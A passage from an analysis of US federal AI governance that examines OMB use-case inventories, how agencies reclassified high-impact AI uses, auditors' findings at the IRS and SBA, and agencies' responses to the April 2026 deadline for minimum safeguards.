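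Selbst still thinks timing matters. Early assessment is part of the first goal, and the second depends on developers recording their reasons as they make decisions, because reconstructing those reasons after something goes wrong may be impossible. The argument draws on law and organizational research and doesn't test any assessment scheme. It also concerns companies that build AI. Compared with those companies, an agency that buys a chatbot knows less about how it works and more about the people who will receive the agency's letters.

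### Whether order and incentives are separate

Suppose the benefits agency plans to spend $9,000 on a year's licences and $16,000 on training. An assessor who advises against the chatbot before the agency spends the money saves it $25,000. Afterwards, the same advice saves almost nothing and makes the manager who approved the purchase look careless. The risk to claimants hasn't changed, but the assessor needs more courage to point it out. People's tendency to stick with a failing project is a further obstacle.

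The order of steps therefore changes the incentives. Bamberger and Mulligan similarly argue that public comments that arrive late are more likely to change details than the choice of technology. Critics of the passport, for example, secured shielding and encryption, but the passport still had a radio chip.

Incentives also change the order of steps. OMB encouraged agencies to publish privacy assessments only after their budgets were final, when the assessments could no longer influence spending. A department has little reason to assess early if nobody can make it do so. Courts enforced the environmental law largely by restoring the order, making agencies stop and complete the assessment before continuing.

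Good incentives can't make up for the lack of a defined use. But an independent assessor with a veto can refuse to approve a chatbot until somebody decides what it is for, which a junior colleague of the buyer probably can't.

A government could separate the effect of incentives from the effect of the order of steps by randomly assigning proposed AI tools, each with a named use, to four kinds of review. The buyer's own team would assess some of the tools, and an independent reviewer with the power to refuse would assess the others. Half of each group would be reviewed before purchase and half after, but always before the tool affected real cases. A separate panel would then test every tool for serious flaws. The numbers below are invented, and show how many of every 100 flawed tools the reviewers might stop or get fixed.

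| Review | If order matters more | If incentives matter more | If independence helps mainly before purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own team, before purchase | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Own team, after purchase | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Independent reviewer, before purchase | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Independent reviewer, after purchase | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The most useful comparison is between an early review by the buyer's own team and a late one by an independent reviewer. If the early review catches more flawed tools, order matters more than incentives. It is also quite plausible that a government needs both an independent reviewer and an early review.

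Without running an experiment, researchers could study organizations that changed one thing at a time. A city might give its advisory reviewers a veto without changing the review date, or move the review ahead of the contract while keeping the same reviewers. Researchers would need a record of the tools that staff first asked about, including those that never reached a formal review. Managers may stop proposing bad tools once they expect a reviewer to reject them, and a count of refusals would miss those tools.

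## What AI use-case inventories record and what they miss

The federal inventory is the closest thing to a full record of the AI tools that US agencies adopt, but it starts too late in the adoption process to show what staff asked for and didn't get. Each entry is a use case, which makes solution-first adoption hard to record, because an agency that buys a tool before choosing a use for it has no use case to report.

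### How the US inventory works

OMB collects the inventory once a year under a 2020 executive order and a later law. For 2025, agencies had to send OMB their entries by 22 December and post a public version by 28 January 2026. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. They may also withhold an entry if publishing it would conflict with the law, but OMB does not let them do so merely to avoid embarrassment.

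Each entry lists the use's stage as pre-deployment (which includes buying the tool), pilot, deployed or retired. The inventories also cover AI built into other software, and agencies are supposed to include any use they are unsure about. How much they have to report about a use depends on the kind of AI, its stage and its risk category.

| Kind of AI | What the agency reports |
| --- | --- |
| Commercial AI for any of 20 common office tasks | One answer per task for the whole agency |
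| Any other use | A separate entry with the problem, expected benefits, outputs, stage and risk category, and more about data and suppliers once a pilot starts |
| A use that looks high-impact but that the agency judges is not | The same entry, plus a written reason |
| A deployed high-impact use | The same entry, plus nine questions on testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and consultation |

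An agency doesn't have to answer the nine questions about a high-impact use that it is still piloting or is about to deploy. Once it has deployed the use, it states whether it has completed an impact assessment, but not when, so an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether the assessment came before deployment.

Even so, OMB asks for more than most governments do. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries and found that few of these registers had any question about appeals, risks or outside evaluation. They distinguish questions that are missing from a register from questions that an agency leaves blank. If the benefits agency leaves a question about appeals blank, a reader can see the gap and complain, but the entry looks complete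 if the register never included the question.

### Why the growth figures differ

Published accounts put the inventory's growth in 2025 at either 69% or 105%. Both figures are based on a 2025 total of 3,611 entries but use different totals for 2024.

| Version of the 2024 inventory | Entries in 2024 | Entries in 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Updated file, 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |

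Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* used the lower base, which is consistent with an early count. In *AI in Action* (2025), Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies. OMB kept adding late submissions, and its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Brookings used this later total, and its 69% figure is better because it doesn't count late 2024 submissions as growth in 2025.

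The late entries also raised the number of uses that agencies had classed as affecting people's rights or safety. The first release included 227 of these, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, and the January file had 351. The difference of 124 matches the number that the Department of Justice reported, so its entries may have been among the late ones.

Even 69% probably overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had added research projects it hadn't previously reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Its use of AI hadn't changed much. Without NASA, the inventory grew by 51%, from 2,115 entries to 3,186. About 9% of the 2025 entries were for uses that agencies had already retired. But Brookings notes that the inventory leaves out AI deployed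 through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

NASA also affects the share of risky uses. Agencies classed 351 uses (16.5%) as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and 445 (12.3%) as high-impact in 2025. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%. The smaller share doesn't by itself show that agencies were avoiding the label, since the number of uses they classed as risky rose.

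### Following a use from year to year

Annual totals can't show what happened to any particular use, so Das and colleagues tried to link entries for the same use across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. This was difficult because agencies often rename their uses. OMB requires an identifier for each use but lets agencies delete that column from their public inventories, and the combined 2024 file had no identifiers.

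The researchers first linked entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles. A program then scored the remaining pairs, giving 72% of the weight to the title, 20% to the description and 8% to the office responsible, and proposed the best one-to-one matches. Finally, the first author reviewed the plausible pairs by hand. For example, he accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

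Of the 2024 entries, 1,332 (62%) were linked to uses in the 2025 inventory. Automatic rules made all but 170 of these links by comparing titles and, in 18 cases, also the office responsible, so the manual decisions can't have affected the results much. Only 150 uses could be followed through all three releases.

In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the linked uses as affecting rights, safety or both. OMB merged these categories into "high-impact" in 2025, and agencies reclassified the uses as follows.

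| Category in 2025 | Uses | Did the agency have to explain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

So 84% kept an equivalent label and 44 uses lost it, which means agencies no longer have to answer the nine questions about those 44 once they are deployed. Of the 28 that moved straight to "not high-impact", 18 came with no explanation, including all of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The rule is backwards because an agency has to explain its decision if it admits that a use looks high-impact, but not if it skips that step.

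Brookings separately matched entries by agency and name and got almost the same result, with 175 of the earlier rights- or safety-impacting uses keeping the label and 32 losing it. The 84% figure is therefore fairly solid for uses that researchers can trace. However, Das and colleagues couldn't trace 79 of the 351 such uses in the 2024 file. If none of those kept the label, the share would fall to 65%.

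In more than half of the cases Brookings found, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine when a system informs a human decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The phrase was already part of the 2024 definition, according to Das and colleagues, so some agencies may have changed how they read the test more than OMB changed the test itself.

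### Reasons that repeat and answers that disappear

Across the whole 2025 inventory, 110 uses were categorized as "presumed high-impact, but judged not to be", and 109 of them had a written reason. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among the 109 reasons. They suggest that many agencies assessed broad types of use instead of individual ones.

Most of the repetition came from the Justice Department, which used the same sentence in all 32 of its entries to restate OMB's definition and deny that it applied. The other 77 reasons had at least 68 different wordings, but different wording doesn't make a reason good. For several entries, the Department of Energy wrote that the use was in development and "impact has not been determined", which justifies postponing the classification but not deciding against the label.

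The Justice Department's standard sentence could have practical consequences. The department's entry for LexisNexis Accurint described the same outputs in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the department classed the use as affecting rights and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025, it moved the use to the new category with the standard sentence, and the question no longer applied.

But the new category also produced explanations where there had been none, for at least 44 of the 110 uses. Agencies had classed these uses in 2024 as affecting neither rights nor safety.

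Das and colleagues also compared the answers to questions that OMB asked in both years. They included only uses for which the agency had to answer both times, so that a change in the rules wouldn't be mistaken for an agency withholding information. This left only 26 uses for which they could compare answers about impact assessments.

The larger comparisons suggest that the answers depended heavily on which department filled in the form. Among 548 linked uses, 110 gained an answer about security approval, 105 of them from the Justice Department. Another 89 lost their answer, 84 of them at VA. In 2024, VA described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, including patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and medical conditions. In 2025, it left those fields blank, with no sign that the system had changed.

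OMB also cut the form from 62 fields to 36, removing a question about whether a rights- or safety-impacting AI system could act without direct human involvement. It added a question about whether the people operating high-impact AI had enough training, but agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of the uses concerned. For 102 deployed high-impact uses, agencies gave no answer about potential impacts. VA accounted for 94 of these, and it completed most of its risk answers after the April 2026 deadline.

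These findings are based on what agencies wrote, so they can't show what agencies did. An agency may have done a thorough assessment and left the field blank, or described an assessment that nobody carried out. The researchers also chose their own matching thresholds. They read closely only the uses with the most reporting requirements, so they know less about how agencies described lower-risk uses, which would include most uses of an office assistant.

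### What auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can question staff and look for uses that nobody wrote down. Its first review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for 2022, and three had reported none. Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as uses with no stage listed. Two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. In 2024, it checked newer versions from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and VA and found that both still had gaps.

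Some of these problems probably arose because the inventories were early attempts. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found similar problems several years later. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses in its internal inventory, 65 of which it didn't have to publish. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The missing benefits could mean that the IRS adopted some tools before anyone knew what they were for, but staff cuts are at least as likely an explanation. The IRS's AI governance team had lost over three-quarters of its people and suspended its quality reviews, and it accepted entries with little more than a name, some contacts and a business unit.

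An inventory can obscure a model's spread to new uses by listing them all under one entry. The IRS developed a model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to choose returns for audits aimed at noncompliance, but the inventory had a single entry for all three uses. IRS officials argued that the goal was similar. GAO thought the uses should have separate entries because they affect different groups of taxpayers and could have different risks. GAO's approach is more useful for risk assessment, because an assessor who read the single entry might examine the research audits and overlook the other two uses.

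Some entries also came very late. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool to identify possible insider threats, but it didn't add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Eleven uses took at least a year or two to appear. An assessor who relied on the inventory to find new projects would have found these well after work had started.

Other uses were missing altogether. The IRS hadn't listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials didn't know the service involved AI. Its criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools that gather online information to build cases. The officials responsible knew the IRS had rules for AI but not that the rules applied to their contracts. Procurement staff had run some keyword searches but had not reviewed all existing contracts for AI, although the IRS had software with an AI feature for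 searching contracts, which it had listed in its inventory.

The Small Business Administration had no public AI use-case inventory until March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate review covering small-business programmes, reports that agency officials couldn't determine why, which they blamed on poor documentation and staff turnover.

### One line for an office assistant

Uses of commercial tools are the hardest to inventory. In 2024, agencies had to state in each entry whether the use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, OMB moved such tasks to a separate file, where each agency answers once for each of 20 tasks, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports, sorting email and generating code. OMB's reason was that it wasn't practical for agencies to report every instance of AI in off-the-shelf software. This is fair, because thousands of entries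 about meeting notes would make it harder to find the few about people's benefits.

The US International Trade Commission reported only commercial tools. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot for nine tasks. For each task, it gives a "Y", the product's name and an estimate of 1 to 100 licences or users, so a reader can't tell whether three people or ninety use Copilot to generate code. Because OMB wrote the list of tasks, an agency could fill in the form from a product description on the day the licences arrived.

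An inventory can therefore list a tool that has no fixed use, but only as a product the agency owns and a set of things people might do with it. A security team that learns of a flaw in Copilot could use such entries to find out which agencies to call. The entries are much less useful to someone who wants to know whether Copilot has affected a decision about them.

The public record is thinnest for the AI that the most federal employees can use. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the commercial file named Copilot, but the file doesn't describe the data or human oversight involved in each use. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the government's major agencies had reported deploying a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop.

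The exception for high-impact uses, which still need their own entries, should cover the most serious cases, but only if somebody notices them. Suppose the benefits agency reports that it uses a chatbot for "first drafts of documents". That description fits both its meeting agendas and its 5,000 monthly letters about eligibility. If the head of claims recognizes that the letters are high-impact, the agency has to add an entry for them and answer the nine questions. If nobody does, the same "yes" covers both uses, and an outsider can't tell from the inventory that an entry is missing.

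The new format also makes it hard to measure growth. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Much of that increase could be real, but reporting also became easier, because an agency could give one general answer instead of writing entries for particular uses.

### When an entry leads to something else

An inventory restrains an agency only if a later step depends on it, such as an assessment that someone must complete or an approval that an official can refuse. For uses labeled high-impact, agencies had to put safeguards in place by April 2026 or stop the use, but a "yes" in the commercial file triggers no such step.

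An agency can keep its AI inventory going after suspending the reviews connected to it, as the IRS did. Its 2024 policy sent AI uses through a central review, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. The IRS suspended those reviews in March 2025, but its internal inventory still grew from 107 uses in late 2024 to 126 in June 2025. In February 2026, the IRS reintroduced expert review for high-impact uses.

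Classification, a later step, can also distort the record, because agencies choose the category that determines how much work they will have to do. This gives them a reason to choose a lower one. The linked entries don't suggest that most agencies did this, since most uses kept their label. But the classifications weren't always consistent. PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the Justice Department's 2025 entries, classed as high-impact by the Office of Justice Programs but not by the Bureau of Prisons. The two offices might rely on the scores differently, or they might have read the same rule differently.

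An inventory can help even when no official step is tied to it. One IRS unit built a tool to find audit issues on a tax form while another unit had a similar tool for the same form. Officials told GAO that they might have avoided the expense if they had known about the other tool. Outsiders can also use old inventories to question an agency. In 2024, DHS reported that people could contest the results of its Hurricane Score, which staff use in managing individual cases. In 2025, it reported that the law ruled out an appeal. DHS hadn't explained the change, but Das and colleagues noticed it because they had both versions.

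They propose four improvements:

- OMB should publish permanent identifiers, keep old answers visible and record changes to the questions.
- Agencies should explain every move into or out of a high-risk category, including who decided and on what evidence.
- Public files should distinguish an unanswered question from one that no longer applies, one awaiting an update and one whose answer the law protects.
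- Agencies should describe human oversight in practical terms, such as what reviewers see, how much time and training they have, and whether they can reject the AI's output.

The first would be an easy place to start, since OMB already requires identifiers. The second would close the gap that let 18 uses lose their label without explanation. Together, the four changes would make it much easier to follow a use that an agency has already described. But they wouldn't require agencies to find uses they haven't described, such as the benefits agency's caseworkers using the office chatbot for eligibility letters.

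## What happened when US agencies had to assess high-impact AI or stop using it

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their high-impact uses of AI or stop them. The results give some evidence on whether mandatory assessment restrains deployment.

### The seven minimum practices

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025 lists 15 kinds of AI use that OMB presumes are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets a benefit and detecting fraud against government services. An agency can conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the conclusion at any time.

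An agency has to follow seven practices for any high-impact use. The last column shows what each might involve for the benefits agency if its chatbot worked out who qualifies and wrote the letters.

| Practice | What OMB asks for | For the letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect real conditions, and a plan to reduce risks | Run old claims through the chatbot and compare the answers |
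| Impact assessment | A signed document on purpose, data, effects and costs | State who could lose money, and how much |
| Monitoring | Regular checks for harm, worse performance or a change in use | Recheck a sample of the letters sent |
| Training | Regular training on the particular system | Show caseworkers the mistakes it tends to make |
| Human oversight | Oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Hold every refusal until a caseworker approves it |
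| Appeals | A timely human review, where appropriate | Let claimants ask a person to look again |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Print a contact address on each letter |

Agencies must complete the first two practices before deployment. But many high-impact uses were already running when OMB issued the memorandum, so even assessments that met the deadline would come after deployment.

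OMB let agencies use their judgement in applying several of the practices. Some flexibility makes sense, because a safety system that has to act instantly can't wait for a person to approve each action. But flexibility also makes it easier for an agency to answer "not applicable" to an awkward question.

Most of the people who apply these rules work for the agency that wants the tool. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment comes from the same agency and can only comment. OMB encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a programme's results accept the risk. That official probably understands the use best, but may also have the most to lose from switching it off. M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant challenging the chatbot in court would need to rely on another law. People who think incentives matter most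 would expect agencies under such a rule to complete the paperwork but rarely cancel a tool.

### Other ways to keep a tool

An agency with none of these safeguards in place in March 2026 had several options besides stopping.

| Option | What the agency had to do | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | Document all seven practices | As long as the agency keeps them up |
| Stop | Switch off the AI function | Until the use complies |
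| Reclassify | For a use on OMB's list, explain the decision in writing and publish a summary | Until someone reopens the decision |
| Waive a practice | Assess the risk of the particular system, report to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary | One year, unless the chief AI officer renews it |
| Run a pilot | Get the chief AI officer's certification, and let people opt out where possible | A "limited" time, with no figure given |

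A chief AI officer may waive a practice only if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The benefits agency might argue, for example, that switching off its chatbot would leave 5,000 people a month waiting for a decision.

The same officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency. Reclassifying a use is also less work than obtaining a waiver and renewing it every year.

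Waivers seem to be rare. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) covered 20 agency compliance plans from autumn 2025. Seventeen of the plans described a process for granting waivers, but no agency confirmed granting one.

The pilot rule allows much of what people who want to try tools first ask for, although agencies are still supposed to apply the minimum practices to pilots where practicable. But a pilot can affect real claims, and Canada's directive covers pilots that do.

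### What the rule kept from 2024

Most of these requirements were already in the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024. As New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* explains, it made agencies carry out impact assessments, real-world testing and independent evaluation before deploying AI that affected people's rights or safety. The memorandum also allowed waivers on the same two grounds.

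Brookings describes the 2024 test as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which sounds broader than "principal basis". But the legal publication Just Security quotes the 2024 guidance as using "principal basis" too.

OMB also approved short extensions for five uses at DHS under the earlier rules, according to FedScoop. By April 2026, agencies had been working on broadly the same safeguards for two years.

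### What agencies reported in April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and compared their replies with the inventories.

| Outcome | What agencies reported |
| --- | --- |
| Complied | VA filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses. Labor listed one high-impact use and said it had all the required practices in place. |
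| Stopped | VA retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. State retired one use that had been in a pilot. Labor said it had paused or discontinued any non-compliant use, and NASA said it had removed them. |
| Reclassified | Energy took two Copilot uses out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took out a records system. |
| Waived | Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. |
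| Unfinished | NASA's one high-impact use still lacked an independent review. State's two remaining uses had no information on appeals. EPA's one deployed use didn't yet meet every requirement. |
| Unknown | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and DHS had posted no update. The General Services Administration's inventory had no risk categories. |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses.

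FedScoop names only 15 agencies, so these results don't give a compliance rate for all 28. Some official statements also seem inconsistent with the inventories. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its review and monitoring plans were unfinished. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed a retired use. The Labor Department may well have stopped using several tools, but its previous inventory didn't give risk levels, so outsiders can't tell which high-impact uses disappeared.

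The Transportation Department was among the departments with no public update in April, even though in autumn 2025 it had described an expert committee that reviewed risky uses and a mandatory system for tracking them. Several Justice Department components had reported before the deadline that their assessments were still in progress, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

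The one waiver is odd because the Department of Energy classed the Los Alamos tool as not high-impact, and only high-impact tools need waivers. The department may have applied the practices voluntarily and recorded the one it skipped, or it may have mislabeled the tool.

### Why the 85% figure is not a failure rate

Brookings reported on 15 April 2026, twelve days after the deadline, that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses had missing safeguard information. The figure came from the 2025 inventories, which most agencies had posted earlier in the year. Agencies were already supposed to answer the inventory's questions by then, but they had until April to put the safeguards in place.

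The figure therefore measures how far agencies had to go, and it counts a use with one blank field the same as one with nine. VA alone probably changed the figure a good deal. The linked study of three inventory releases found that 94 of VA's deployed high-impact uses had no answer about potential impacts. In April, VA reported 90 deployed uses with the fields filled in and four that it had moved out of deployment, which also adds up to 94.

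VA published a lot of new information in a few months. It might have carried out the assessments long before reporting them, or staff might have written them quickly to meet the deadline. Of the 94 uses, 90 (96%) stayed in deployment.

### Two labels for Copilot

The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Taking them out of the high-impact category exempted them from the minimum practices.

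OMB's test applies to a use, but these entries are named after products. Energy may have been right that most of what staff do with Copilot is low-risk, but a scientist at Oak Ridge could use it to tidy up an email or to draft a safety procedure for a hazardous chemical. Drafting the procedure is closer to the kind of work OMB presumes to be high-impact, so a single label for Copilot can't be correct for both uses.

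The same gap limits what VA's 90 completed entries show. The deadline didn't apply to the clinical notes that staff were writing with VA's two chat tools, because the department hadn't classified those tools as high-impact.

### Homeland Security's late update

DHS had some of the most serious uses and one of the latest updates. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that had been presumed high-impact but were judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, since May 2025. In January ICE still had not finished the app's impact assessment or established a fail-safe or an appeal process.

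DHS posted its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. It had been through a partial government shutdown in the spring, which may explain some of the delay. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. It had also changed several labels:

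- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had previously published.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025.
- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process didn't apply.

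The licence-plate change shows how agencies could use the pilot exemption to keep using high-impact AI without assessing it. OMB intended the exemption for limited trials of a proposed use, but this tool had already been in operation for months. DHS might have cut the tool back to a real trial, though it gave no explanation in the inventory.

The upgrade of the screening tool's label is better evidence that reviewing a label can add protection. Brookings also found that eight uses across the government gained a high-impact label between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, while 32 lost an equivalent one.

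DHS also retired three high-impact uses. One was a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water. Another was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to estimate whether people with immigration cases would abscond. The third screened résumés for ICE. It went into use in January 2026 with its testing, impact assessment and independent review all unfinished.

### Whether the deadline stopped anything

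If the rule ended any deployment, it was probably that of the résumé tool. ICE began using it without the required safeguards and retired it within about six months. But NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool, possibly the same one, sent ICE recruits to offices without training. Bad publicity or a fall in applications could also have led ICE to retire it. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that ICE dropped the Hurricane Score because it didn't help as the agency had intended.

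The updates from VA, State and DHS show nine high-impact uses that the agencies retired or moved back to an earlier stage: four at VA, one at State and four at DHS. That is about 2% of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories. The true number is higher, because Labor and NASA didn't give figures and other agencies posted nothing. But agencies had already retired about 9% of all the uses in the 2025 inventory before the deadline, so a few more retirements could have happened without it.

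To show that an assessment restrained a deployment, an agency would need to publish what the assessment found and what changed as a result. For instance, the benefits agency could report that it stopped letting the chatbot decide who qualifies because testing found too many wrong refusals. If the entry is only "impact assessment completed", readers can't tell whether the assessment changed anything. The public record also can't show how many tools staff decided not to propose because of the rules, which could be the larger effect.

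The IRS provides clearer evidence that the deadline didn't always work. In September 2026 its inspector general examined five AI uses and found testing documents for only one, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said staff had done the data checks but had not prioritized documenting them.

The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) likewise reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some uses. Unless the IRS had waivers, OMB's rule required it in April to switch off any high-impact use that lacked an assessment. It seems to have kept at least some of these uses running, and an inspector general could only recommend that it follow the rule.

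### The hiring memo

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged agencies to exclude more uses from the high-impact category. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that four uses are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, so an agency that follows this advice for résumé screening still has to document its reasons.

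OPM's argument depends on whether the decision rests on the official's own reasoning. If an official reads the application, compares it with the job's requirements and reaches an independent conclusion, the AI summary is only an aid. OPM accepts that if officials merely approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. It applies similar reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates.

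This reading of "principal basis" is sensible but hard to apply, because an agency has to classify the tool before deployment, when it doesn't yet know whether busy officials will keep reading the applications.

The condition also conflicts with the reason for buying the tool. Suppose an office receives 400 applications and takes 15 minutes to read each one, or 100 hours in total. Reading only the AI summaries might take 3 minutes each, or 20 hours. To stay outside the category, officials have to review the whole application as well as the summary, which eliminates most of the 80-hour saving. References to the right page would still save some time. But an office that saves most of the 80 hours is probably relying on the summaries, in which case it should be following the minimum practices.

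Staff shortages make that more likely. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considers such oversight unsustainable with its reduced workforce. This is a reason to doubt that every agency can spare people to read every file, though it doesn't show how the department's hiring staff work.

OPM has a stake in the answer. It wants to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and its post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the current average at 87. OPM also runs the government's hiring software and is adding AI features to it. In the same post, OPM argues that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. That may be true, since the high-impact label doesn't forbid a use.

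Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clear instructions were a step forward, but he objected mainly that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). OPM keeps some protections for every hiring tool. Agencies must check that the tool applies veterans' preference correctly and is accessible to disabled applicants, and they must keep a way for people to request reconsideration of an adverse eligibility decision. For résumé screening, OPM also asks for sample checks of accuracy. But an agency can skip the full impact assessment and its independent review.

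### The fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

The SBA's case casts doubt on agencies' reports that they have no high-impact uses. In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. Its first public inventory, posted in March, listed seven uses but not the pilot. Officials told auditors that those seven were "not close to full implementation", according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

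The agency's inspector general found the pilot anyway and thought it met the definition of high-impact AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general seems to have the better argument, because OMB's list includes both loans and fraud detection. The managers could still be right if investigators built each case from other evidence. But the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, so it had little to support its answer beyond the managers' opinion.

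The agency could instead have relied on the pilot exemption, provided that its chief AI officer had certified the pilot and it stayed small. In July, however, the SBA announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that by then the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over about $10 billion in suspected fraud. Palantir's software may have played a part in only some of those suspensions. But a wrongly suspended borrower would want to know whether anyone had tested the model and how to appeal, and the high-impact label requires an agency to address both.

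The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including that it set up a process for finding every AI use and improve how it identifies the high-impact ones. The inspector general looked beyond the inventory and the agency's own labels, which a reporter comparing published inventories can't easily do.

### A broader waiver at Homeland Security

DHS's latest AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, could make the department's own rules easier to avoid. It lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the waivers require no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

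A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should continue to apply to the seven minimum practices. The directive matters more for rules that only DHS has made, because OMB's renewal and publication requirements don't clearly cover waivers of those rules. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. If they are right, outsiders would be less likely to learn of such a waiver.

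The directive also changes the job of the department's privacy chief, who used to have to ensure that AI did not erode privacy protections and now has to ensure only that it complies with them. The chief AI officer can waive the directive's rules. In autumn 2025, the department's chief information officer also held that post. If one person still holds both jobs, the official who can excuse a tool from the rules is also responsible for supplying the department with technology.

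## Whether assessments changed deployments in other governments and in companies

Like US agencies, public bodies in Canada, the Netherlands and California decide which of their own tools need safeguards. New York City employers that use software to choose staff make similar decisions. Comparing these cases with the US agencies helps to show whether the weak US results come from OMB's rule in particular or from a problem that such rules share.

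### Canada's assessments and its AI register

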